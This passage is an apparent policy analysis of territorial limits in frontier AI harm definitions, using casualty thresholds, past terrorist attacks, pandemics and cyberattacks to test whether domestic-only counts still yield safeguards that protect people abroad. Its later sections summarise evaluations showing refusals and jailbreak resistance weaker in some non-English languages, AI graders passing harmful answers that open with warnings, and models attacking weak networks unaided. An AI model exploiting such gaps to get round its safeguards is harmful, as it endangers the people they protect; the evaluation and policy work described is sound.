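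The exception matters most when an attacker aims the harm at other countries. The attacker might design a weapon to damage crops that only some countries depend on, or start a war between two distant powers. A large food exporter could have few deaths in the resulting famine, and its law might not cover the catastrophe even though a model from one of its own companies had made it possible. This case is much closer to an ordinary attack on a foreign city than to extinction, although it is far larger than such an attack.

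### What preventing extinction is worth to one country

A law can cover extinction and still give it too little weight. A risk is covered once the deaths it could cause pass the casualty threshold, so 51 deaths count the same as 8 billion. But the number of deaths matters a great deal when officials decide how much a safeguard is worth, and a territorial limit can exclude most of them from that calculation.

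American agencies put a dollar value on saving lives by studying how much people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,300 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life.

The following table applies a value of $13 million to a measure that cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage point. Spread over a decade, that cut reduces each person's risk by about 1 in 10,000 a year, similar to the changes in risk that researchers usually study.

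| Population counted | People | Expected lives saved | Value at $13 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country about the size of Iceland | 390,000 | 390 | $5 billion |
| California | 39.5 million | 39,500 | $514 billion |
| United States | 342 million | 342,000 | $4.4 trillion |
| World | 8.2 billion | 8.2 million | $107 trillion |

The world figure uses the American value for everyone, which is generous compared with government practice but avoids treating people in poorer countries as worth less. On this basis, if each country considers only its own population, the United States counts about 4% of the benefit and the small country counts about one part in 21,000.

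Four per cent may still be enough to justify a lot of prevention. Shulman and Thornley tested this with a package of American government programmes against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They chose cautious assumptions because they wanted an argument that would work even for someone who cared only about Americans alive today.

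Shulman and Thornley considered catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people rather than everyone. With a world population below 9 billion and an equal risk for each person, an American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying. Cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points then saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. This is lower than the 342,000 in the table because some people survive and because they used a US population of 330 million.

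At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assumed that the government pays all the costs immediately and gets all the benefits ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the value to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and that share alone is worth about $517 billion. With assumptions they consider more reasonable, including a cut of 0.5 percentage points and a value of $11.8 million a life, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

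The weakest part of the calculation is the estimated reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and suggest that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They do not derive this 0.1 percentage point reduction from evidence about each programme. It seems plausible, but on their cautious figures the package's benefits would not cover its cost if the true reduction were below about 0.06 percentage points.

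The case is stronger for AI than for the whole package, because most of the money would go to preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. At the same cautious values, this spending would pay for itself if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Even someone who thinks AI is much less dangerous than Ord does could consider that achievable. So a country as large as the United States has good reason to spend far more than $10 billion on prevention if the spending is effective, even if it counts no foreign lives.

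Counting only domestic harm can still rule out measures that are worth taking. Shulman and Thornley give the example of an intervention that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage point. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost.

### Small countries and future generations

Defence against asteroids is a useful comparison. The economist Scott Barrett uses it in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) as an example of a global public good, which benefits every country, including those that don't pay for it. If a large asteroid were heading for Earth, a rich country would gain more from deflecting it than the mission would cost, so it would have a reason to act even if no other country contributed. The mission would protect every other country too.

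This supports the view that self-interest can protect the world from extinction, but only where one country's effort is enough, as when a single mission stops an asteroid. Careful regulation of American developers doesn't stop a careless developer in another country from building something that kills everyone. Barrett distinguishes problems like this, where the outcome depends on the "weakest link". AI has some features of both kinds of problem. One country could pay for safety research that every developer can use, but it can't ensure by itself that they all use it.

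Small countries also have a strong incentive to free-ride. The country of 390,000 people would gain about $5 billion from a 0.1 percentage point cut in extinction risk, which gives it a reason to contribute. But if the United States pays for the whole programme, the small country gets the same protection without contributing. Even if its harm definition fully covers extinction, its government could still spend almost nothing on preventing it.

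The problem is more serious if such a country hosts a frontier developer. Suppose a new model would bring the country $6 billion in income and taxes but raise the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage point. Counting only deaths within its territory, the government values the expected loss of life at about $5 billion and approves the model. Worldwide, the expected loss is 8.2 million lives. The territorial limit changes the decision even though it has no effect on whether extinction counts as a catastrophic risk. The United States would reject a model with the same benefit and risk, because its own expected loss would be $4.4 trillion.

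Domestic cost-benefit analysis also leaves out nearly everyone who has not been born. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because humanity could recover from the first but would lose its whole future in the second. The domestic death tolls barely differ, at about 339 million Americans in the first war and 342 million in the second. A worldwide count of deaths also leaves out future generations, so the territorial limit does not cause the omission.

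Shulman and Thornley accept that future generations may matter, but they do not want governments to base policy on them. They are arguing against longtermists, who give great moral importance to how the distant future goes. Shulman and Thornley argue that if governments treated the loss of all future people as overwhelmingly bad, they would have to impose extreme sacrifices on people today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. They want governments to fund whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, plus projects such as refuges for rebuilding civilization if people today are willing to pay for them. They claim this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy.

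That claim is most convincing for cheap measures that nobody has yet funded. It is less convincing for AI regulation that would delay valuable products, because people today may lose a great deal. Shulman and Thornley themselves mention that very cautious regulation could deprive people of new medicines and consumer goods. Concern about extinction also doesn't depend entirely on future people. Someone might think it especially wrong for one generation to destroy everything that earlier generations built and passed on. A domestic calculation counts this concern only if people today are willing to pay to prevent that destruction.

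### Weighing benefits against risk under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act's standard for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" would require safeguards good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Anyone applying the standard would have to consider the probability and magnitude of both. So once a risk meets the harm definition, it matters whether extinction is counted as 342 million deaths or 8.2 billion.

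Private verifiers, licensed by the Commerce Department, would apply this standard to the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The bill does not tell the verifiers whose benefits and whose deaths to count, and it does not require them to express either in dollars. But they must still compare the two somehow, and a simple example shows how much the choice of whom to count can matter.

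Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $1 trillion to Americans and another $1 trillion to everyone else, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction. At $13 million a life, the expected loss of American lives is about $445 billion. If the verifier considers only Americans, the benefits are more than twice the expected loss and the model passes. If the verifier includes everyone, the benefits are $2 trillion and the expected loss is about $10.7 trillion, so the model fails.

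With these benefits, the model passes the domestic version of the test if the chance of extinction is below about 1 in 4,400, and the worldwide version only if it is below about 1 in 53,000. The territorial limit changes the result only between those two figures. The model fails both versions at a 1% risk and passes both at one in a million. Probably no verifier could reliably tell a risk of 1 in 5,000 from one of 1 in 50,000, so disagreement about the probability could easily matter more than disagreement about whose deaths to count.

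The two figures differ because Americans in the example receive half of the benefits but make up only 4% of the people at risk. If each country received benefits in proportion to its population, the domestic and worldwide tests would give the same answer. The benefits of a model built by an American company seem more likely to be concentrated in the United States than spread that way.

The most lenient calculation would count benefits worldwide but deaths only in the United States. The bill's wording makes this easier than it should be, because the standard refers to the benefits of a model used in "interstate or foreign commerce", and a developer could reasonably include the model's value to foreign customers under that phrase. If the verifier then counted only American deaths, the model in the example would pass at any extinction risk below about 1 in 2,200.

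Even without a territorial limit, the standard also requires less of developers than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would. In the domestic version of the example, suppose a $1 billion safeguard would halve the risk. It would save American lives worth about $220 billion in expectation, so it would easily pass a cost-benefit test. But the model meets the bill's standard without the safeguard, because its total benefits already exceed its total risk.

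Failing the standard would not necessarily stop a model. The bill's section on verification allows a developer to be fined for refusing an assessment or for giving a misleading account of its response, but sets no fine for failing the standard. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the model within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can then consider an emergency order. In other cases, much would depend on the Under Secretary's regulations, which must set minimum requirements for assessments. Those regulations could instruct verifiers to count benefits and deaths on the same basis, although the standard does not require this.

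## Testing the definition against attacks that kill tens or hundreds

Extinction passes a domestic count because no country escapes it. Most attacks miss nearly every country, so the result depends on how many of the victims are at home. Let N be the number of people an event kills or seriously injures worldwide, T the casualty threshold, and h the share of those victims who are in the home country. The domestic count is h × N, and the event passes if

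h × N > T, which is the same as N > T/h.

If an attack has 200 victims and 10% of them are in the home country, the domestic count is 20. With the same spread, an attack would need more than 500 victims to pass a threshold of 50.

### Dispersed and concentrated events

In the simplest dispersed event, everyone in the world faces the same risk, so the home country's share of the victims equals its share of the world's population, p. The event passes when N is greater than T/p. The United States has about 342 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, so p is about 4.2%. If T is 50, an evenly spread event needs about 1,200 victims worldwide before more than 50 of them are in the United States.

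The table gives the same calculation for other jurisdictions. The last column shows the result if people in the home jurisdiction face a tenth of the average risk.

| Jurisdiction | People | Share of world population | Victims needed, even risk | Victims needed, a tenth of the average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 450 million | 5.5% | 900 | 9,100 |
| United States | 342 million | 4.2% | 1,200 | 12,000 |
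| California | 39.5 million | 0.48% | 10,400 | 104,000 |
| New York State | 20 million | 0.24% | 20,500 | 205,000 |
| A country about the size of Iceland | 390,000 | 0.005% | 1.05 million | 10.5 million |

These figures are illustrative, because none of these jurisdictions has a frontier AI law that sets a threshold of 50 and explicitly counts only domestic victims. If New York had kept its earlier threshold of 100 and counted only New Yorkers, an event spread evenly across the world's population would have needed 41,000 victims to meet it.

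A territorial limit excludes far more victims when a U.S. state adopts it than when a large country does. If an event had 5,000 victims spread evenly across the world's population, about 209 would be in the United States, 24 in California and 12 in New York. The event would easily meet the threshold under a federal law that counted only domestic victims, but would fall short under a California or New York law that counted only victims in that state.

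The figure of 1,200 is also an average. If chance alone decided who the victims were, an event of that size would have more than 50 American victims slightly less than half the time. An event would need about 1,600 victims to make more than 50 American victims nearly certain.

The territorial limit matters for concentrated events of any size, because h is close to either 1 or 0. If the attack happens at home, 51 victims are enough to meet the definition. If it happens abroad and h is zero, no value of N is large enough. A chemical attack that killed 200,000 people in a foreign city would then have the same domestic count as one that killed 200.

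### Travel, targeting and hospitals

Real events depart in both directions from the convenient assumption of even spread, partly because of travel. An infectious disease moves along airline routes, so it tends to reach countries with busy airports early, while a remote island may have time to close its borders. This probably raises h for the United States in the first weeks of an outbreak.

An attacker's choice of target can change h far more. If half the victims are American because the attacker wanted to kill Americans, an attack with just over 100 victims passes. If the attacker's enemy is the government of a country with few American visitors, h may be zero. People who commit mass murder for political reasons usually have a particular enemy, so targeted attacks rarely produce anything close to an even spread of victims.

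A country with plenty of intensive care beds, antidotes and vaccines should lose fewer of the people exposed than a country without them, which lowers its share of the deaths. Its domestic count falls less than its deaths do, because a patient whom doctors save may still count as seriously injured. But rich countries tend to have older populations, which raises their deaths from diseases that mostly kill the old.

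### Four past attacks under three rules

The attacks below did not involve AI, so no AI law would have applied to them. They are useful test cases because their casualty figures are known, and a future attacker who used a model might cause a similar number of casualties. The home country here is the United States, where most leading frontier developers are based. The victims of each attack can be counted in three ways: all victims, victims on US soil, or US nationals wherever they were.

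The closest case to the chemical attack on a foreign city is the March 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, in which members of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on several trains. Fourteen people died, the last of them 25 years later. More than 5,000 sought medical treatment, but most had mild symptoms. Doctors classed roughly 50 as severely ill and nearly 1,000 as moderately ill.

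Even if victims in every country count, the Tokyo attack therefore meets the definition only under some readings of "serious injury". The deaths alone are far below the threshold of 50. Adding the severely ill brings the total to between 50 and 65, depending on the source and on how many of them later died. Adding the moderately ill brings it to about 1,000. A narrow reading could exclude one of the best-known chemical attacks in history.

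In November 2008, ten gunmen from the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba attacked Mumbai and killed about 166 people, including six Americans. They went to places where foreigners were likely to be, including two luxury hotels, a popular café and a Jewish centre. The death toll of a "single incident" here depends on whether the sites are counted together. The gunmen killed 36 civilians in one hotel, 32 hostages in the other and 10 people at the café. It seems better to treat the whole operation as one incident, since one group planned it and carried it out together, but a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could argue for counting each site separately.

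On Easter Sunday 2019, suicide bombers in Sri Lanka attacked three churches and three hotels. The death toll is now 270, including a woman who died of her injuries in 2024. Of the dead, 220 were Sri Lankan, 49 were foreign, and the nationality of one is unknown. The attacks killed 11 citizens of India, 8 of Britain, 6 of China, 3 of the United States and 9 of today's EU member states.

No foreign country came close to 50 deaths. The 49 foreigners killed would together fall just short of a threshold of "more than 50", although two seriously injured foreigners would take the total over it. Officials also needed time to establish the death toll. They first reported 359 deaths, and the health ministry later cut that figure by 106 after matching DNA to remains. A count by nationality takes at least as long, because someone has to identify the victims first.

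The attack on the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow in March 2024 killed even fewer people from outside Russia. CBS News' *19 convicted over Moscow concert hall attack claimed by ISIS* gives 149 deaths and more than 600 wounded, while Zuchrinata's *Russia jails 15 men for life over concert hall terror attack* (2026) gives 150 deaths. Another count, of 151, includes 143 Russians, eight citizens of other former Soviet republics and no Americans.

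| Attack | All victims | Passes 50 if everyone counts? | Deaths on US soil | American deaths anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, 1995 | 14 dead, roughly 50 severely ill | Depends on "serious injury" | 0 | 0 |
| Mumbai, 2008 | About 166 dead | Yes | 0 | 6 |
| Sri Lanka, 2019 | 270 dead, at least 500 injured | Yes | 0 | 3 |
| Moscow, 2024 | 149 to 151 dead, more than 600 wounded | Yes | 0 | 0 |

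The last two columns leave out the injured, whose nationalities are harder to find. Including them is unlikely to change the result, because Mumbai would have needed 45 seriously injured Americans and Sri Lanka 48.

Two weeks before the attack, the US embassy in Moscow publicly warned that extremists planned to strike large gatherings there, including concerts. American officials say they also passed intelligence to Russia under a policy that requires US intelligence agencies to warn people in danger. Russian officials deny receiving anything specific. A US AI law that counted only domestic casualties would count none from this attack, even though the US government had tried to prevent it.

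### What counting nationals adds

The formula also works for nationality. If f is the share of victims who are home nationals, the event passes when N exceeds T/f. Americans made up 3.6% of the dead in Mumbai, so an attack with the same mix of victims would need to kill about 1,400 people before more than 50 were American. With Sri Lanka's mix, the figure is 4,500. No Americans were among the dead in Moscow, so an attack with that mix would not pass however many people it killed.

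Americans made up a slightly smaller share of the dead in Mumbai than of the world's population, even though the gunmen chose places popular with foreigners. Most people in a foreign city are local, and foreign visitors come from many countries.

Counting victims by nationality instead of location makes a real difference when many people from one country are together abroad, most obviously on airliners and at embassies, military bases and holiday resorts. The 2002 Bali bombings killed 202 people, 88 of them Australian. None died on Australian soil, but the attack would easily qualify under a rule that counted Australians anywhere. The 1988 bombing of an American airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie killed 270 people, including 190 Americans, so it would also qualify under a rule that counted Americans anywhere.

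A rule that counted only nationals would leave out foreigners killed in the country. In Sri Lanka, it would have excluded the 49 foreign victims. A definition therefore works better if it counts everyone killed in the country as well as nationals killed abroad.

### Where mass-casualty attacks happen

The four attacks were chosen because they are well known, so they can't show how often the territorial limit would matter. The *Global Terrorism Index 2026*, published annually by the Institute for Economics & Peace, a think tank in Sydney, records 5,582 deaths in 2,944 terrorist attacks in 2025. That is an average of fewer than two deaths per attack, so the great majority would fall below a threshold of 50 even without the territorial limit.

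The twenty deadliest attacks of the year all took place in seven African countries: Burkina Faso, Niger, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria, Mali, Somalia and Benin. Fourteen of them each killed more than 50 people, about 1,010 in total. The fifteenth killed 50, so on deaths alone it would miss a threshold of "more than 50".

None of the fourteen happened in the United States. The country had 28 terrorism deaths in 13 attacks in 2025, its highest toll since 2019, and one vehicle attack caused half of them. By deaths alone, fourteen attacks that year would therefore have passed the threshold under a worldwide rule, and none under a rule limited to American soil.

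Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, with a few in Europe. The Institute for Economics & Peace attributes just under 94% of terrorism deaths to sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa, and South Asia. Colombia accounts for about another 4%. So at least 97% of the deaths happened outside the United States, China and Europe, and the American share was 0.5%.

This is a poor forecast of where attackers would use AI, though. Only 1% of the deaths in 2025 occurred outside countries affected by conflict, and the deadliest attacks were mostly armed assaults on villages and military posts. Many of the victims were soldiers. Insurgents who already have rifles and car bombs may have little use for a frontier model's help with chemistry. A group that wanted such help might be more like Aum Shinrikyo, which had laboratories and trained scientists in a rich and peaceful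 country.

A more neutral assumption is that AI-assisted attacks would happen in proportion to population. About 96% would then take place outside the United States, and about 73% outside the United States, China and the EU combined. The United States might attract more than its share, especially from attackers with a grievance against it, but it would have to attract many times its share before most mass-casualty attacks happened there.

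The places most at risk also change faster than legislatures amend laws. The Sahel, the belt of countries along the southern edge of the Sahara, had under 1% of terrorism deaths in 2007 and more than half in 2025. Over the same period, deaths fell by 99% in Iraq and 95% in Afghanistan. A law that counted only deaths in countries its drafters listed as vulnerable could soon be out of date.

One year is also a small sample for large attacks. The deadliest attack of 2025 killed 120 people, compared with 237 in 2024 and more than 1,100 in 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel. The Hamas attack killed more than 40 Americans, according to the US government. Its total toll was close to the 1,200 that an evenly spread event would need to meet the threshold, but it would not have qualified if only deaths on American soil counted, and it might have narrowly missed if American deaths anywhere counted. Including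 serious injuries could have brought the number of Americans above 50.

### Pandemics

The victims of a biological attack can be concentrated in one place. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so if it were released in a foreign city, nearly all the victims would be there, as in a chemical attack. But if a pathogen spreads easily between people, travellers can carry it home before anyone knows about the attack.

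Natural outbreaks vary in how evenly deaths are spread across countries. The 2009 influenza pandemic killed roughly 280,000 people in its first year, by a common estimate. About 12,500 of them (4.4%) were in the United States, which is almost the share that an even spread would predict. At that share, a pandemic would pass the domestic death threshold at a little over 1,100 deaths worldwide.

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa between 2014 and 2016 killed about 11,300 people. That is more than nine times the 1,200 deaths needed to pass a domestic threshold of 50 if deaths were spread evenly, but only two people died in the United States, and both had caught the disease in West Africa. With the same distribution of deaths, the epidemic would have had to kill about 280,000 people to pass the threshold. Ebola spreads through contact with body fluids, and American hospitals could isolate the few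 patients who reached them.

SARS, a respiratory disease that spread internationally in 2003, shows how much the location of deaths can depend on a few travellers. It killed 774 people worldwide, 43 of them in Canada and none in the United States. If deaths had been distributed in proportion to population, Canada would have had about four and the United States more than thirty. An infected traveller brought the disease to Toronto, where it spread through hospitals. Canada's deaths alone would have fallen just short of a threshold of 50, but including seriously ill patients would probably have put the total over it.

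A government that tests widely and keeps good records will also count more domestic deaths than one that doesn't, even if the same number of people die. The United States reported about 17% of the world's confirmed COVID-19 deaths, around four times its share of the world's population. Part of the gap is real, but many countries missed a large proportion of their deaths.

For the United States, the territorial limit stops mattering at about 1,200 victims worldwide if Americans face the average risk, at 12,000 if they face a tenth of it, and at 120,000 if they face a hundredth. A pandemic that killed a million people would meet the definition in all three cases. It might not meet one limited to California, because at a hundredth of the average risk it would kill only about 48 Californians.

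A developer testing a model before release can't know which of these patterns an engineered outbreak would follow. If the pathogen could plausibly spread like influenza, preventive duties would apply even if the definition counted only domestic casualties. The territorial limit matters more for pathogens that the home country's health services could contain but poorer countries could not.

### Cyberattacks that cross borders

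For a cyberattack, h depends on who uses the vulnerable system. Suppose malicious code disables a type of hospital equipment and a third of the affected hospitals are American. If a third of the deaths are also in America, the attack passes an American domestic threshold at just over 150 deaths. If no American hospital uses the equipment, the domestic count stays at zero however many patients die.

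Confirmed deaths from cyberattacks are rare, so the alternative threshold of $1 billion in property damage may matter more. The same formula applies, with money in place of victims. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's economic output. If damage were proportional to output, an attack would need to cause about $4 billion in damage worldwide before more than $1 billion of it occurred in the United States. California produces a little under 4% of world output, so the worldwide damage would need to reach about $27 billion for the state to pass the same threshold.

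In June 2017, the malicious software NotPetya spread through a Ukrainian accounting program and then to multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. If the damage had been distributed in proportion to economic output, the US share would have been about $2.5 billion and California's less than $400 million. The attack would therefore have met the damage threshold if all damage in the US counted, but not if only damage in California did.

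The real American figure depends on where a multinational company suffers its losses. FedEx, based in Tennessee, lost about $400 million, largely because the software crippled TNT Express, its Dutch subsidiary. A rule limited to American soil might leave that loss out, while a rule that protected American owners would include it. Merck, an American drug company, claimed losses of $1.4 billion, which might pass the threshold by itself. But a court would first have to decide how much of the damage was in the United States and whether lost sales count as damage to property.

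An attack on one country's infrastructure can harm only that country, even if the attacker is abroad. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours, and the outage did not spread to other countries. If a similar attack kept the power off for weeks in winter, hundreds of people could die, none of them on American soil.

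## Whether safeguards built for the home country also protect people abroad

An attack on a foreign city usually adds nothing to a count of domestic casualties, but a developer chooses its safeguards months before an attack, without knowing where it will happen. This is the basis for a good argument that territorial limits are harmless.

1. Preventive duties depend on what a model can do.
2. A model that can help someone kill 100 people in a foreign city can usually help someone kill 100 people in a city at home.
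3. The risk at home therefore passes the threshold by itself, and the developer has to assess and reduce it.
4. The resulting safeguard works wherever the user and the victims are.

If all of this is right, a law that counts only domestic deaths protects people abroad just as well as a law that counts everyone. A safeguard that the developer built to protect people in Chicago would also make the model refuse to help an attacker poison 200 people in a foreign city.

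Government testing of AI models fits the argument that safeguards built for the home country also protect people abroad, because the tests typically measure capabilities that don't depend on location. One example is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of a Chinese company's open-weight model by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). One test requires a model to write working attacks on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. People in Lagos and Los Angeles use the same Chrome, so the result applies equally to both cities. CAISI also tests whether models answer sensitive questions about biology, and those answers are likewise the same in every country.

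The argument holds even if an attack at home is unlikely. If attacks happened in proportion to population, about 1 in 24 would hit the United States. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 200 people somewhere in the world. The chance of such an attack in the United States is then about 1 in 24,000 each year. A developer might say this is too small to be a "material" risk under the FRONTIER Act, but it would struggle to leave chemical weapons out of its tests altogether, because the bill names them as a cause of catastrophic risk.

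The smaller number matters more when someone decides how much to spend on a safeguard. Halving the risk in this example would save 0.1 lives a year in expectation, worth $1.3 million at $13 million a life. Only about $54,000 of that benefit would go to Americans. If the safeguard cost $500,000 a year, a calculation that counted only Americans would reject it, and people abroad would lose the protection too. Under such a calculation, people abroad benefit only from safeguards that the risk at home can justify.

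### How much models help with mass-casualty attacks

Safeguards matter only if models can help someone kill many people. The most direct evidence on biology is a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use leading language models, and 76 had only the internet. Four people with models completed the main workflow, compared with five without, and the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants.

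The people with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6, so the models might have hindered people or helped them a lot.

The trial has serious limits as evidence about today's risk. So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The models it used are now more than a year old. The participants were beginners, unlike Aum Shinrikyo's scientists, and the tasks did not include making chemical weapons.

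Models do much better on written tests. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), they outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and diagnosing failed experiments. On open-ended chemistry and biology questions, they first matched the expert baseline in 2024, and UK AISI now finds that they exceed it by up to 60%. A written answer can't replace laboratory practice, which may explain why the novices in the trial gained so little. If so, a model would be more useful to someone who already has laboratory skills.

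Developers have acted without waiting for better trials. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biology two months later. More recently, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, warned that people would be able to do harm with models' cyber abilities, and soon with their biological ones (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). These expert judgements don't establish how much a model raises the chance that an attack succeeds.

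The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer, because a test can run the whole attack on computers. UK AISI's simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the two most capable closed models completed the path in six and seven of ten attempts. However, killing 50 people would take much more than breaking into a company's network.

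### Safeguards that differ by customer

A developer that offers a model only abroad can argue that the model creates little risk at home. The argument is weak if anyone abroad can use the model online, since a foreign user can plan an attack on the developer's country as easily as on any other. It is much stronger if the developer installs the model on a foreign government's closed network, where a few hundred officials use it. Any deaths the model contributed to would then probably be among that government's own people or its neighbours. A harm definition that counts only domestic deaths would give the developer little reason to test for these, and a law limited to the home market might not cover the model at all.

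Companies usually sell the same model at home and abroad. Some safeguards are trained into the model's weights, such as refusing dangerous requests. Others run alongside the model, such as filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and the developer can turn those off for a particular customer.

Developers already provide models without separate safeguards, such as filters, for testing. CAISI used such versions to measure what the leading American models could do, although the public versions have these safeguards. A company could offer a similar version to a foreign ministry that found the filters inconvenient. If the law required filters only to prevent deaths in the home country, and the ministry had no plausible way or wish to cause deaths there, the regulator would have weak grounds to object.

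Restricting who can use a model can protect people everywhere. Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and gave it to selected organizations for defensive security work. An attacker abroad can't easily get such a model. But if most of the selected organizations are in the developer's own country, hospitals and utilities elsewhere get less help finding their weaknesses before attackers do.

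Controls can also vary with the user's language. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These controls concern politics, and differences in the training text might explain part of the gap. Still, China's rules protect what its government considers the interests of the domestic public, and the model's answers fit those rules most closely in the language that public uses. A safety law that counted only domestic deaths could similarly encourage refusals that work best in the home language.

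### Refusals in other languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by an international network of AI safety institutes and other government bodies. Singapore led the test, and Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and used them to test two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Human reviewers decided whether each response was acceptable.

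The safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. Averaged across languages, reviewers judged acceptable about 85% of one model's responses and 74% of the other's, and every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. For jailbreaks in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable response only about half the time. But on privacy, English scored about 8% below the best language for one model and 14% below it for the other.

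This largely supports the spillover argument, because most of the protection carried over to languages as different as French and Telugu. But an average can be misleading here, because a single useful answer can help an attacker even if the model refuses many other requests.

The results may not hold for weapons, which none of the five categories covered. Most languages also had only one test run and few reviewers, and both models were small and are now old. The same network's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2025) examined AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, but it did not cover chemical or biological weapons either.

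Companies have not filled that gap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that frontier developers set up, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that tests for these dangers are especially concentrated in English. Developers rarely do safety training in other languages, and when they do, they choose a few widely used ones. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

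A developer could also test in another language and still miss the problem. Many tests use a second AI model to grade the answers, because human reviewers are slow and expensive. Vij and colleagues found that their AI grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Most often, the grader had accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful content anyway.

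A harm definition that counts only domestic casualties still gives developers some reason to improve safeguards in foreign languages, since someone who wants to attack the home country can write in one. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that tests against deliberate misuse cover more languages than ordinary testing does, because an attacker can choose any language.

The territorial limit would matter more when developers choose which languages to test in detail. Nobody can test 7,000 languages in depth, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests giving priority partly to languages with many speakers and to those that dangerous groups use. A developer that counted only American deaths would look for groups that threaten Americans. It might test Russian and Arabic thoroughly but give little attention to Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in Nigeria and Niger. Some of the deadliest attacks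 of 2025 took place in those two countries.

### Weaker targets and local enemies

A model that can help kill 100 people abroad can't always help kill 100 at home, because some places are easier to attack. The Frontier Model Forum cites the example of a country with few controls on access to biological materials. An answer that poses little risk elsewhere might meaningfully help an attacker there, because the remaining obstacles are smaller.

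Suppose a model could help someone contaminate a city's water supply. In the developer's home country, the utility would notice quickly, and 30 people would become seriously ill. In a foreign city without good monitoring, 300 people would. Only the foreign attack passes a threshold of 50, so a developer that counts only domestic victims could conclude that the model poses no catastrophic risk of this kind.

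That conclusion would be hard to defend in a large country, because the developer has to consider any foreseeable attack that passes the threshold, including one on the worst-protected town. An American developer would need to believe that no American utility was as vulnerable as the foreign one. A developer in a small, rich country with uniformly good infrastructure could defend the conclusion more easily.

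Tests of Kimi K3, another of Moonshot AI's models, suggest that weakly defended places could become vulnerable first. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks without human guidance if someone gives it initial access. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result may not apply to a well-run hospital. A model with these abilities might threaten clinics in a poor country before it threatened large American hospitals, although many small American clinics also have weak security. Because models improve quickly, foreign targets might be the only vulnerable ones for just a short time.

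Groups with no interest in attacking the developer's country weaken the spillover argument less than they might seem to. As long as one plausible attacker wants to use a chemical weapon there, the developer has a reason to prevent the model from helping, and the same refusal denies help to a group whose only enemy is its own government.

The developer's motive matters more when a safeguard depends on recognizing the user. A developer may close accounts linked to organizations on its own government's terrorism lists but know nothing about a militia active in one foreign province. The militia's questions might look innocent to a reviewer who has never heard of the places they mention. If the law counted deaths abroad, the developer would have a reason to hire a reviewer who knows those places.

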